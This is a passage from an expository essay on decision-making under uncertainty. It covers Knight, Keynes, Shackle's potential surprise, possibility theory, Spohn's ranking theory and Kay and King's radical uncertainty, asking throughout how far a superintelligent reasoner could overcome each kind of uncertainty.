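The method works less well for more unusual cases. Learning from other industries assumes that this factory resembles its industry about as closely as other firms resemble theirs. That is reasonable for a textile mill, but much less so for the first factory to make a new kind of product, or for any factory in an economy that superintelligent machines have just started to change. A long record of forecasts has a similar weakness, since a forecaster who is good at predicting next month's sales may be bad at predicting next century's politics, and building a record on century-long questions takes centuries. Knight also pointed out that the quality of a person's estimates depends on how many he has to make.

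Some writers hold that any probability for a single human decision is arbitrary. An article in Mises Daily links this view to Knight, to the economist Ludwig von Mises and to Ludwig's brother Richard, a mathematician who defined probability as a frequency in a long series of similar events. Knight's own evidence counts against it. He reported that underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, insured businesses against the cancellation of a coronation, and insured the weather in places with no weather records. Their premiums covered their losses, provided that they estimated competently and cautiously. These risks had nothing in common except that underwriters had judged them, but that was enough to group them into a rough class. The historian Angus Burgin reads Knight as thinking that such methods are only "a thin gloss" over the uniqueness of future events, but they still worked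 well enough to keep Lloyd's in business.

Knight gave moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take less care, as one reason the manufacturer couldn't insure his factory extension. An insurer can't easily tell whether the venture failed through bad luck or because the manufacturer stopped trying. In 1987 the economists Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell based a new reading of Knight on this point. They argued that he assumed people have subjective probabilities, and that by uncertainty he meant risks that insurance markets can't cover because of moral hazard and similar problems. This reading fits his theory of profit well, because it explains why entrepreneurs carry business risks themselves. But it fits badly with other passages, such as his claim that the typical business risk can't be insured because people can't measure it, and that they can't measure it because they can't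 put it into a class.

On LeRoy and Singell's reading, a superintelligent manufacturer could know the exact odds of everything and still face uncertainty, because its insurer couldn't check what it was doing. This problem of trust would go away if the insurer could inspect the manufacturer's reasoning and conduct.

In Knight's theory of profit, a few people who know what they are doing can profit among many who don't. One superintelligent firm among human ones would likewise make large profits. If several such firms competed, and each knew how good its own forecasts were, they would bid up the price of labour and machines until most of the profit was gone. Persistent profits would suggest either that the firms couldn't tell how good their judgement was or that something was limiting competition, and an outsider might find it hard to tell which.

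### Keynes's logical relations

Whereas Knight wrote about classes, Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, described probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. In a valid deduction, the evidence guarantees the conclusion. Other evidence supports a conclusion only to some degree, and Keynes thought that this degree, like the guarantee, does not depend on anyone's opinion. He compared probability to distance, because a conclusion has a probability only relative to some evidence, just as a place is three miles away only relative to another place. New evidence gives the conclusion a new probability without making the old one false.

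A superintelligence would have more evidence than we do, so its probabilities would differ from ours, and both sets could be correct. It might also see logical relations that humans miss. People can know axioms for centuries without noticing that a theorem follows from them. On Keynes's view, they could also have evidence that makes a medical theory 90 per cent probable and not realise it.

But Keynes thought that many of these relations have no numerical value. Suppose someone setting out for a walk sees that the barometer is high, which points to dry weather, and that the clouds are black, which points to rain. He thought rain may then be neither more likely than not, less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not. People can still rank some such probabilities. Rain is more likely given a low barometer and black clouds than given black clouds alone. But they can't rank every pair, and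 they can't always find a number equal to a given probability. In modern terms, the walker's probability looks like a credence of 0.4 to 0.6, which is below 0.7 but not above, below or equal to 0.5.

If Keynes is right, a cleverer walker with the same evidence would do no better, because the first walker missed nothing in it. But with good records, either walker could look up how often it has rained under black clouds with a high barometer and get a numerical probability, even if Keynes was right about the original evidence. A superintelligence would face this problem only when all the evidence it could get was still weakly relevant to a question, such as whether a new form of government will last a century.

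All this assumes that the relations exist. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey denied that they do in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926. He wrote that most people then accepted the essentials of Keynes's view, and the philosopher C. D. Broad (1922) had substantially agreed with it in his review of the *Treatise*. Ramsey said that he could not perceive the relations Keynes described, and he suspected that nobody else could either, since people agree so little about which relation holds between any two propositions. He proposed treating probability as a person's degree of belief, measurable by the bets the person would accept. Keynes conceded much of this in his 1931 review of Ramsey's collected papers, though he thought that Ramsey had not fully explained what makes some degrees of belief rational.

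Ramsey's objection succeeds against anyone who claims simply to see how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion, but it might not succeed against a superintelligence. Suppose that several superintelligences with different designs and histories examined the same evidence and kept arriving at the same probabilities, even where Bayes' rule left them free to differ. That would be some reason to think they had found a real relation between evidence and conclusion. If their probabilities differed, Ramsey would look right. A superintelligence could then have a precise degree of belief in anything, but the evidence would not make its number better than a rival's slightly different one. Ramsey's theory removes Keynes's reason for thinking that some probabilities have no number, and it also removes the idea of a correct number that a more capable reasoner would find.

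### Weight, war and the price of copper

Keynes also distinguished the probability of a conclusion given the evidence from the amount of evidence, which he called the weight of the argument. He wrote that new evidence may raise or lower the probability but always increases the weight. The probability may also stay the same. Suppose a Bayesian's starting guess that a bent coin will land heads is 0.5, and that this guess counts as much as two tosses. The formula for the failing valves then gives her these credences.

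| Tosses so far | Credence in heads | Credence after ten more tosses, all heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 10, with 5 heads | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 1,000, with 500 heads | 0.5 | 0.505 |

The middle column stays at 0.5 although the weight rises a great deal. The weight shows up in the last column, just as new draws would move a sharp Bayesian more for Ellsberg's unknown urn than for the known one. Weight alone is therefore no reason to give up single probabilities. But you can't tell from the figure 0.5 whether it came from a thousand tosses or none, and someone deciding whether to bet now or toss the coin a few more times would want to know.

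A superintelligence would have arguments of great weight, in Keynes's sense, on most subjects. But evidence can also reveal ignorance. A historian who finds the catalogue of a burnt archive learns that it held thousands of documents she will never read. The weight of her arguments has increased, but she may reasonably feel less sure of her conclusions.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) returned to uncertainty while defending the economic theory he had published the year before. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in the sense he meant, that life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and that even the weather is only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest in twenty years' time, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. He saw no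 scientific basis for calculating any probability about these matters and wrote, "We simply do not know." *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out that in the 1936 book he had said that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable", and had referred readers to his old chapter on weight. So the distant price of copper may be uncertain because there is too little evidence about it, whichever way that evidence points.

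More information would have helped with some of these examples more than others. Keynes's article appeared in February 1937, and that November Hitler told his military commanders that he meant to take territory by force. Anyone who knew about that meeting had a much better basis for a probability of war than Keynes did, so some of the uncertainty about war came from plans that other people kept secret. The price of copper depends partly on ore deposits, which geologists can survey, and partly on demand twenty years ahead, which depends on inventions and policies that don't exist yet. A superintelligence could surely narrow the range of reasonable probabilities for the price, but it is hard to see what would narrow that range to a single probability.

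Records of what people expect would help a superintelligence less than their quantity suggests. Keynes thought that people cope with uncertainty by assuming that the present will continue, trusting that current prices correctly reflect future prospects, and copying the majority. If he was right, a million records of investors' copper price forecasts provide far fewer than a million independent pieces of evidence, because most of the investors were watching one another.

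Economists mostly did without the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Bhide reports in *Uncertainty and Enterprise* that George Stigler, a student of Knight's, admired Knight's account of competition without uncertainty but thought the part on uncertainty lacked structure. Milton Friedman, who also studied under Knight, rejected the distinction in his textbook *Price Theory*. Following Savage, he said we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

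Friedman's approach often predicts choices well, and Knight had already conceded much of it. He wrote that the difference between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty does not affect conduct when only a single case is at stake. The approach does fail for Ellsberg's bettors, whose choices fit no single probability. Even where it succeeds, it describes an agent's choices and does not show that the evidence supports the probability. Suppose two superintelligences study the same mines, patents and governments. One acts as if copper has a 20 per cent chance of doubling in price within twenty years, and the other as if the chance is 30 per cent. Friedman could describe both. Knight would ask which record of similar cases favours one figure over the other, and Keynes would ask what in the evidence does. If the two machines can find nothing that does, they face Knightian uncertainty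 about copper, even though each has a sharp credence.

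## Shackle's potential surprise and possibility theory

Knight and Keynes asked whether the evidence people have supports a probability. G. L. S. Shackle thought that for the most important decisions, part of the relevant evidence does not exist yet, because it depends on choices that people have not yet made and that nobody could deduce from a record of the present. He therefore gave up probabilities for such decisions and proposed measuring how surprised a person would be by each outcome.

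### Decisions that make the future

*The Kaleidic Economics of G.L.S. Shackle* quotes Shackle's 1961 claim that every decision brings something new into the world, so nobody can use knowledge of the past, "no matter how perfect or complete", to predict what comes next. He also suggested that a thought may contain something that no logical process, however powerful, could deduce from the thinker's past. If he was right, a superintelligence would face the same limit. He still thought that some things could not happen. In a world without order, he argued, choosing would be pointless because no act would constrain what came next.

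The essay claims that if human choice is real, the future is open. Someone who thinks that choices have causes like other events can deny that choice is real in this sense. Even an undetermined choice may have odds, as radioactive decay does. A city registrar can't say whether a particular couple will marry next year, but she can forecast the number of weddings quite closely. Shackle's better argument is that probabilities make sense only when someone can spread them over a complete list of outcomes, and an original idea adds an outcome that nobody had listed.

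His claim is also somewhat plausible for a reasoner's own choices. A superintelligence that could predict every human would still have to make its own decisions, and it couldn't treat a decision as a known fact in its forecasts until it had made it. If there were several superintelligences, each would also have to predict others about as complex as itself.

Shackle also held that some decisions, which he called crucial experiments, destroy the conditions for repeating them. *G.L.S. Shackle*, a book by the economists Peter Earl and Bruce Littleboy, quotes his example of Napoleon's decision to fight at Waterloo. Napoleon couldn't fight the battle a hundred times and count how often the Prussians arrived too late. If he had won, he wouldn't have needed to repeat it for a long time, and after he lost, he couldn't.

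*Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) applies the idea to the British government's decision in early 2020 not to impose a strict quarantine at once. By the time it did, the virus had spread too far to contain with little harm.

A decision that can't be repeated can still have odds. If someone throws a fair die once and then melts it down, the chance of a six was still 1/6. What matters is whether we can learn about the decision from other cases, and a general can learn something from other battles and other late allies. Shackle's point does count against recommending a gamble only because its average result is good, since Napoleon would never receive the average. But the standard defence of expected utility doesn't depend on repetition, because its axioms about preferences apply to single choices too.

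### Measuring surprise

The potential surprise of an event is how surprised a person would be if it happened while she still saw the world as she does now. It is zero if she sees no obstacle to the event. The maximum, which Derbyshire sets at 10, means that she considers the event impossible.

Suppose a laboratory invents a thin film that lets heat through in only one direction. The inventors expect its main use to be in windows, but they think it might turn out to be in cooling computer chips. They give windows a potential surprise of 0 and chips a potential surprise of 1. Derbyshire reproduces the axioms from Shackle's 1961 book, and the most important ones work like this:

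- "Windows or chips" is only as surprising as its least surprising part, so its potential surprise is 0.
- In a complete list of rival hypotheses, at least one must have a potential surprise of 0, because one of them has to be true. Several may have 0, or all of them.
- The surprise at a hypothesis turning out false equals the smallest surprise attached to any of its rivals. The inventors would therefore be surprised to degree 1 if the main use were not windows.

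Describing someone's belief in a hypothesis takes two numbers, their surprise if it is true and their surprise if it is false. The inventors believe in windows because their surprise would be 0 if the hypothesis about windows were true and 1 if it were false. If both numbers were 0, they would have no opinion.

Now the inventors add "something we haven't thought of" to the list, because people often find unexpected uses for inventions. If they had credences of 0.9 for windows and 0.1 for chips, giving the new entry 0.1 would mean scaling those down to 0.81 and 0.09. With potential surprise, they can give the new entry a 1 and leave windows at 0 and chips at 1. Shackle called such an entry the residual hypothesis, and he thought it worked only with a measure that doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. Derbyshire adds that people tend to give a catch-all category too little probability, and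 then have to cut the probabilities of known dangers when something new emerges.

The advantage is smaller than it looks. A Bayesian's comparison of the two known uses doesn't change either, since the odds are still 9 to 1 in favour of windows. And with potential surprise, the new entry can still weaken the inventors' beliefs. If they see nothing to prevent an unforeseen use and give it a potential surprise of 0, then by Shackle's own rule the surprise at windows not being the main use falls from 1 to 0, so they no longer believe that it will be windows. Derbyshire writes that how strongly someone disbelieves one outcome doesn't affect how strongly she disbelieves the others. That is true for the known uses here, but belief in windows depends on disbelief in all its rivals.

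### Choosing by a focus gain and a focus loss

In *Potential Surprise and Choice* (2014), Earl and Littleboy report that Shackle, in his 1949 book, rejected both using probabilities as weights and adding up scores over rival outcomes. He thought a decision-maker's attention settles on two outcomes of each option. A large gain attracts attention, but less if it would be very surprising. The focus gain is the gain that is most striking after allowing for surprise, and the focus loss is the most striking loss.

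In Derbyshire's example, an investment of 5,000 dollars has a focus gain of 25,000 dollars, with a surprise of about 4 out of 10, and a focus loss of 10,000 dollars, with a surprise of about 3. Shackle left it to each person how much surprise reduces attention, but as an illustration, suppose an outcome's pull on attention is its size × (1 − surprise/10). The 25,000-dollar gain then has a pull of 15,000, compared with 10,000 for an unsurprising gain of 10,000 dollars and 8,000 for a gain of 40,000 dollars with a surprise of 8. The investor compares this focus gain and loss with the pairs for her other options and picks the option whose balance of gain and loss she likes best.

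The rule ignores all outcomes except the focus outcomes. Suppose two investments have the focus outcomes above, but the unsurprising results are all gains of a few thousand dollars in the first and all losses of a few thousand in the second. An investor who looked only at the focus outcomes would have no reason to prefer the first. Other rules for acting without odds, such as maxmin expected utility, also concentrate on bad cases, but they average over the outcomes under each probability function.

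Derbyshire thinks that attention to extreme outcomes might have led the British government to impose a quarantine immediately, and he blames the delay partly on a habit of calculating expected values from poor early estimates. But averaging doesn't have to make planners complacent. Suppose they thought it equally likely that cases were doubling every 3 days and every 6 days. A 14-day delay would then multiply cases by about 25 or about 5, an average of 15. If they had settled on a single doubling time of 4.5 days, they would have expected cases to multiply by only about 9. Ignoring their uncertainty about the growth rate would have misled them more than averaging the two outcomes.

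Shackle's theory is more useful as advice about finding options. In *Decision* (1986), he described a decision-maker who has to invent the actions and consequences she will choose among, and who stops only at a deadline. Derbyshire discusses a self-driving car whose brakes fail as it approaches a crossing, so that it must hit either the pedestrians or a wall. A human driver with enough time would look for a third option. A superintelligence would probably find more options before the same deadline, but it might still miss some.

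### Possibility and necessity

Shackle's work was one source of possibility theory. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave the theory its name in 1978, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade went on to develop it. It gives every outcome a number from 0 to 1, and at least one outcome must get a 1. *Belief revision and incongruity* (2023) gives the link with Shackle as a formula in which surprise is 1 minus possibility. Shackle's rule for "A or B" therefore becomes a rule about the larger number:

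possibility(A or B) = the larger of possibility(A) and possibility(B)

necessity(A) = 1 − possibility(not A)

Suppose windows have a possibility of 1, chips 0.4 and an unforeseen use 0.1. The possibility that the main use is something other than windows is 0.4, the larger of the other two values, so the necessity of windows is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The necessity of chips is 0, because windows are fully possible.

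Possibility theory represents complete ignorance by giving every outcome a possibility of 1, and it does so more neatly than probability can. Suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres. Spreading probability evenly over side lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has a side of 1 metre or less. Spreading it evenly over volumes, which can be up to 8 cubic metres, gives 1/8 for the same event. Laplace's advice to treat cases evenly therefore gives different answers depending on what one measures, whereas the possibility is 1 either way. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025) lists this ability to represent ignorance among the things that probability theory cannot do.

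### Ranks, and learning from evidence

None of this explains how to learn. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn makes this his main criticism of Shackle in *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning* (2013), because Shackle used conditional surprise in his rules but never defined it. Spohn wanted a theory of plain belief, the kind people express when they say that it will rain without giving a number. Treating such belief as high probability leads to contradiction. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who believes everything with a probability above 0.99 therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win.

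Spohn instead gives each possibility a whole number, called its rank, for how firmly the person disbelieves it. A rank of 0 means no disbelief, and at least one possibility must have it. As with potential surprise, the rank of "A or B" is the smaller of their two ranks. A person believes A if "not A" has a rank above 0. In the lottery, every ticket's winning has a rank of 0, so she doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose. The rule for conditioning is

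rank(B given A) = rank(A and B) − rank(A)

It follows that the ranks of independent events add up. Shackle's axioms imply instead that a combination of events is no more surprising than the most surprising of them, given the others. If ten unrelated coincidences each have a surprise of 1, all ten together still have a surprise of 1 on Shackle's scale, whereas their ranks add up to 10. A fraud investigator would want the sum, because ten unrelated coincidences together are more suspicious than one.

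Ranks behave like rough orders of magnitude of probability. If a rank of 1 stands for a probability of about one in ten, a rank of 2 stands for about one in a hundred. Spohn proves an exact version of this for infinitely small probabilities. This explains why his rules resemble those of probability, except that they add ranks where probabilities would be multiplied and take the smallest rank where probabilities would be summed.

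In the film example, almost all orders after two years come from chipmakers. The probability of this would be 0.01 (rank 2) if the main use were going to be windows and 0.9 (rank 0) if it were going to be chips. Each use's new rank is its old rank plus the rank of the evidence given that use, minus the smallest such total on the list. With only these two uses on the list, the total is 0 + 2 = 2 for windows and 1 + 0 = 1 for chips. Subtracting 1 leaves windows at 1 and chips at 0, so the inventors now believe that the main use will be chips.

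With the third entry on the list, they also need to know how surprising the orders would be if the main use turned out to be one nobody had thought of. The table shows two answers. In one, the orders are no surprise (probability 0.9, rank 0), because early buyers mostly want the film for uses people already know about. In the other, the orders are rather surprising (probability 0.09, rank 1).

| Situation | Windows: probability, rank | Chips: probability, rank | Unthought of: probability, rank |
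|---|---|---|---|
| Two uses listed | 0.90, 0 | 0.10, 1 | not listed |
| Third entry added | 0.81, 0 | 0.09, 1 | 0.10, 1 |
| After the orders, two uses listed | 0.09, 1 | 0.91, 0 | not listed |
| After the orders, no surprise under the third | 0.05, 1 | 0.45, 0 | 0.50, 0 |
| After the orders, rather surprising under the third | 0.08, 1 | 0.83, 0 | 0.09, 1 |

Adding the third entry, an unforeseen use, to the list changes the probabilities of windows and chips but not their ranks. But what the inventors should believe depends on how surprising the orders would be under an unforeseen use, and they have no good way of choosing that number. If the orders would be no surprise, the inventors can't say whether the main use will be chips or something else, but if the orders would be rather surprising, they conclude that it will be chips. Shackle's measure makes it easy to add the residual hypothesis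 to the list, but a reasoner who wants to learn still has to say what that hypothesis predicts, just as a Bayesian does.

Shackle proved that learning an answer that is not at all surprising cannot make another hypothesis less surprising. In the example, the potential surprise of chips falls from 1 to 0 only because the orders were surprising. The Bayesian counterpart is that a person's credence today must equal the credence she expects to have, on average, after learning something.

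Spohn also allows for evidence that people only partly trust. A rumour about the orders and an audited account of them can both count as evidence, but with different firmness. He avoids a maximum rank because no later evidence could lower it. Shackle's absolute maximum and a credence of 0 both have this defect.

### What the numbers mean

If a forecaster gives many events a probability of 10 per cent, about one in ten should happen, and a record of outcomes can show whether they did. A surprise of 3 implies no particular frequency, so a record can't show that it was too high. Derbyshire sees this as an advantage, because the scale encourages people to imagine outcomes for which they have no data. He reports a randomised trial in which people named more extreme outcomes when asked for surprising values than when asked for values that were extreme but still probable. The method is useful for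 people whose imaginations are too cautious, but the trial doesn't show whether the outcomes they imagined were worth preparing for.

Without averages, it is also hard to weigh a small chance against a large prize. *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (2013) objects to Dubois and Prade's possibility-based theory of choice because, under one of its axioms, losing 1,000 dollars for certain would be no worse than a gamble in which losing 1,000 dollars and gaining 1 million were equally possible. The paper's own theory, which uses ranks, makes no such assumption about attitudes to risk. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) notes some promising applications of possibility theory but judges that it did not revolutionise decision theory.

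Possibilities can be read as upper limits on probability. Possibilities of 1 for windows, 0.4 for chips and 0.1 for an unforeseen use then describe a set of probability functions, each of which assigns at least 0.6 to windows, at most 0.4 to chips and at most 0.1 to an unforeseen use. An event's possibility is the highest probability that any function in the set assigns to it, and its necessity is the lowest. These limits can be checked, at least in one direction. If far more than 40 per cent of events with a possibility of 0.4 happened, that possibility was too low.

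This committee can also come from a single probability function. If windows, chips and an unforeseen use have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a common method gives each outcome a possibility equal to the total probability of all outcomes no more likely than it, which yields 1, 0.4 and 0.1. Converting back requires a further rule, because the same possibilities are also consistent with other probabilities, such as 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The conversion to possibilities also loses a lot of information. For example, all six faces of a fair die get a possibility of 1, just as they would under complete ignorance.

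Sets of probabilities can express some things that possibilities can't. The committee's credences in rain, for example, run from 0.4 to 0.6. The matching possibilities would be 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather, but possibility theory requires one of them to be 1. Possibilities for red and black also can't distinguish Ellsberg's two urns. In the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, neither colour is more possible than the other, so both get a 1, as they do in the urn whose mix nobody knows. Telling the urns apart requires assigning possibilities to the mixes. Every mix in the unknown urn has a possibility of 1, while in the known urn only the even mix does.

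Possibility can't simply be an upper limit on probability if reasoners who start from ignorance are to learn. Suppose the inventors start with a possibility of 1 for both windows and chips. After the orders come in, they can multiply each possibility by the probability of those orders under that hypothesis, then rescale so that the highest is 1 again. The possibility of windows then falls to 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. But a committee whose credences in windows covered everything between 0 and 1 would still have members who were nearly certain of windows, however strong the evidence was, so its upper limit would stay at 1 instead of falling with the possibility.

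According to Spohn, the statistician Glenn Shafer showed that Shackle's measure is a special case of his own belief functions, which measure how far evidence supports a claim. Spohn points out that if someone starts with beliefs of Shackle's kind and updates them by Shafer's rule on evidence she only partly trusts, her new beliefs will generally not be of Shackle's kind.

### Possibility in machine learning, and with plenty of data

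Spohn admits that ranks work poorly for statistical data, which a superintelligence would have in abundance. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50 or 60 per cent of the time. Neither hypothesis gives reason to disbelieve heads or tails on any one toss, so every toss has a rank of 0 under both. The ranks still sum to 0 after a million tosses, so they never favour either hypothesis.

Possibility functions that use exact likelihoods avoid this problem. If every heads rate for a coin starts with a possibility of 1, then after some tosses, each rate's possibility is the probability of the results under that rate divided by their probability under the best-fitting rate. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, a rate of 0.6 has a possibility of 1 and a rate of 0.5 has 0.82. After 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the possibility of 0.5 is below 10^−80. With this much data, a Bayesian would reach nearly the same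 view from almost any prior.

*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of function to neural networks that classify images. Such networks often give confident answers about images unlike any they were trained on. A full Bayesian treatment would average over every plausible setting of the network's parameters, which takes too much computation. Ni and colleagues replace the average with a search for a maximum. They rate each setting by how well it fits the training data compared with the best-fitting one, and give each prediction the rating of the highest-rated setting that produces it.

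Even that search takes too much computation for a large network, so they train a network to approximate the result directly. They assume that the network is flexible enough to fit any single training example without affecting how it handles the rest. Its output gives the most plausible label and an estimate of how much evidence there is, and low evidence indicates that the image is unfamiliar.

On a standard set of images of ten kinds of object, the network labelled 92.0 per cent correctly, against 91.9 per cent for its closest competitor among similar methods. When the training images were very unevenly divided among the ten kinds, it scored 68.8 per cent, five points ahead of the next best method. In a test with a hundred kinds of object, however, one competing method was slightly better at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Combining several ordinary networks also gave higher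 accuracy than a single network trained by the new method.

The scores for spotting unfamiliar images depend only on whether the network rated familiar images as better supported than unfamiliar ones. They don't show what its numbers mean, so the problem with Shackle's scale remains. A new image has no label to fit, so the network's uncertainty about it depends on how the network extrapolates from its training. Ni and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula stops the network from starting in a state of complete ignorance, which was one of the theory's main attractions. The network also has a fixed list of ten labels, so it can signal that an image is strange but can't add a new kind of object to the list.

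*Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data* (2026) uses possibilities for the training labels instead. A doctor labelling a scan might consider a benign growth entirely possible and a malignant one possible to degree 0.3, without wanting to give probabilities. The training target is the probability distribution that fits the label and is closest to the network's current prediction. The trained network still gives probabilities. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning* applies possibility to statistical models, again searching for a maximum instead of averaging. A statistician with a probability model of the data can design a possibility function that gives the true value a possibility of 0.05 or less in at most 5 per cent of cases. Its numbers can then be checked, but only because of the probability model.

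A superintelligence would have less need for possibility measures to save computation. It might still use them to describe how little some evidence establishes before any prior is added, or to keep an unforeseen use on a list without assigning it a probability. But it could look up thousands of past inventions and count how often the eventual main use was missing from the inventors' early lists. If that happened 30 per cent of the time, 30 per cent would be a reasonable starting probability that a similar invention's main use is unforeseen, and later inventions could test that figure. That would leave potential surprise for the cases that no such record covers, such as the first inventions by machines far more capable than any earlier inventor, where nobody could check whether a surprise of 1 should have been a 5.

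## Kay and King: futures that cannot be listed in advance

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), John Kay and Mervyn King introduced general readers to Shackle's doubt that all possible outcomes can be listed in advance. They accept that probability theory works for roulette wheels and insurers' mortality tables, but argue that most situations in life involve radical uncertainty, in which people understand the causes of events too poorly to know probabilities or make forecasts.

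### Puzzles, mysteries and small worlds

Kay and King divide problems into puzzles and mysteries, terms they borrowed from intelligence analysis. A puzzle has an answer that people can recognize when they find it. The number of submarines in a rival navy is a puzzle, even if the navy keeps it secret. What the rival's government will want in fifteen years is a mystery, because it isn't settled yet and the question may stop making sense. According to spdrdng's *Summary of Radical Uncertainty*, Kay and King think the biggest mistake is to turn a mystery into a puzzle by inventing numbers, and they give the Brexit campaign as an example.

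They also use an idea from L. J. Savage, whose axioms are the usual foundation for sharp credences. In 1954 Savage illustrated his theory with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten.

| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
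| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

If the cook has a credence that the egg is rotten and a value for each outcome, he or she can work out the best act. Savage called a situation like this a small world. A similar table for a whole life would need every act open to a person and every way the world could turn out, and Savage thought it would be ridiculous to use his theory that way. Kay and King say that later economists forgot his warning. According to Project Syndicate's *What to Do About Radical Uncertainty*, those economists instead assumed that people can know the consequences of their decisions in advance and put numbers on them.

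One of the book's main examples is the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him probabilities ranging from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent that bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama said it was fifty-fifty and later ordered the raid. Kay and King praise him for seeing that the percentages hid how little anyone knew.

However, whether bin Laden was in the house was a puzzle by Kay and King's own definition, since there were two possibilities and one was already true. The advisers didn't know the odds, but they may not have needed exact ones. Suppose the benefit of raiding the right house was twice the harm of raiding the wrong one. A raid was then better than doing nothing if the probability that he was there was above 1/3, so almost all of the advisers' figures supported it. A superintelligence could have narrowed the range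 of estimates by checking the analysts' past estimates and how much the analysts relied on the same evidence. The raid's consequences were closer to a mystery, because they depended on how Pakistan's government and bin Laden's followers would choose to respond.

Kay and King advise people facing a mystery to ask "What is going on here?", which Cottam, in *What is going on here?*, calls the question at the heart of the book. They also recommend having a robust and resilient "reference narrative", their term for an account of how one expects things to go. For example, a couple might expect both of them to work until they are 65. If they have savings, and skills that other employers want, they can cope when one of their employers closes for a reason neither of them imagined. In its review, *Radical Uncertainty*, Publishers Weekly objects that the book relies too heavily on anecdotes, some of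 them fictional. Stories about leaders who did well without probabilities don't show how those leaders would have done if they had used them.

Kay and King think that computers are good at puzzles with fixed rules, such as chess, whereas evolution equipped people to cope with mysteries. Language models have since blurred that contrast, because they will answer almost any open-ended question, well or badly. An article from the Mises Institute defends a newer version of it, claiming that language models operate under risk and not Knightian uncertainty because they calculate a probability for each possible next word. The article grants that people disagree about whether such systems can handle an undefined list of outcomes. Its claim confuses the list of possible next words, which is complete, with a list of possible outcomes, since a model can combine those words to describe an invention that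 no earlier text mentions.

Felin and Holweg (2024) have a better argument. They argue that AI won't replace human decision-making under uncertainty, because AI learns from records of the past. Their example is powered flight, which most of the evidence available in 1900 counted against. The Wright brothers had a theory about what was missing. They split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to get the data they needed. This is a good objection to a machine that can only extend past patterns. But a superintelligence could also form a theory and build a wind tunnel, so the example doesn't show that it would be limited to the data it started with.

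### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, and the physicist David Deutsch developed it in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). It goes roughly like this:

1. What happens to a society depends heavily on what its members will discover.
2. To describe a discovery well enough to predict it is already to have made it.
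3. So nobody can predict what they will only learn later.
4. So nobody can predict the parts of the future that depend on those discoveries.
5. So nobody can list those parts of the future or give them probabilities.

Popper made every part of Kay and King's argument except the conclusion about lists and probabilities. He also said he had a proof that no predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. Deutsch went further and rejected probabilities. He pointed out that people in 1900 didn't think the internet was unlikely, because they had never conceived of it.

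The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used the wheel to show why predicting a discovery seems to require making it. If someone in the Stone Age predicts the wheel, he has to explain what a wheel is, and in doing so he invents it. But people can often describe an idea without knowing whether it is right. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, any mathematician could write down that the theorem was true or that it was false. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914, eighteen years before the discovery of the neutron, which makes them possible. Unlike real atomic bombs, his went on exploding for days, but he had described something like the real weapon without knowing how to build it.

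People can also predict the effects of discoveries without knowing what the discoveries will be. A club player can't predict a chess computer's moves but can be almost certain that it will beat him. Engineers correctly expected solar panels to keep getting cheaper before anyone knew which improvements would lower the cost. Popper and Deutsch are right that we can't predict the detailed content of future knowledge, but we can sometimes still say something useful about its consequences.

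Kay and King's argument works better for discoveries that change which questions people ask. Richard Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, imagines someone 200 years ago asking whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. That person could sensibly lower their credence because some unknown science might overtake physics, but would almost certainly not have thought of computer science.

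A superintelligence could predict many human discoveries by making them first, but it couldn't do that with its own future discoveries or those of equally able rivals. Devereaux (2019), in *Approaching the Singularity Behind the Veil of Incomputability*, expects the uncertainty horizon, the time beyond which we cannot say what the world will be like, to get shorter as technological change speeds up. A farmer in 1100 could be fairly confident that his grandchildren would plough much as he did. A society of superintelligences would know vastly more than the farmer, but it might not be able to predict its own future as far ahead.

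### The dispute over whether futures are computable

In the *Academy of Management Review*, scholars of entrepreneurship have argued about how far AI can overcome uncertainty of this kind. Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, say that Knightian uncertainty presents entrepreneurs with four related problems. A firm that plans to sell home batteries would run into all of them:

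- **Actor ignorance:** the firm doesn't know some things that are already true, such as what a rival is testing in its laboratory.
- **Practical indeterminism:** its success depends on things that nothing has settled yet, such as next year's rules on electricity prices.
- **Agentic novelty:** other people, and the firm itself, will come up with products and uses that don't exist yet.
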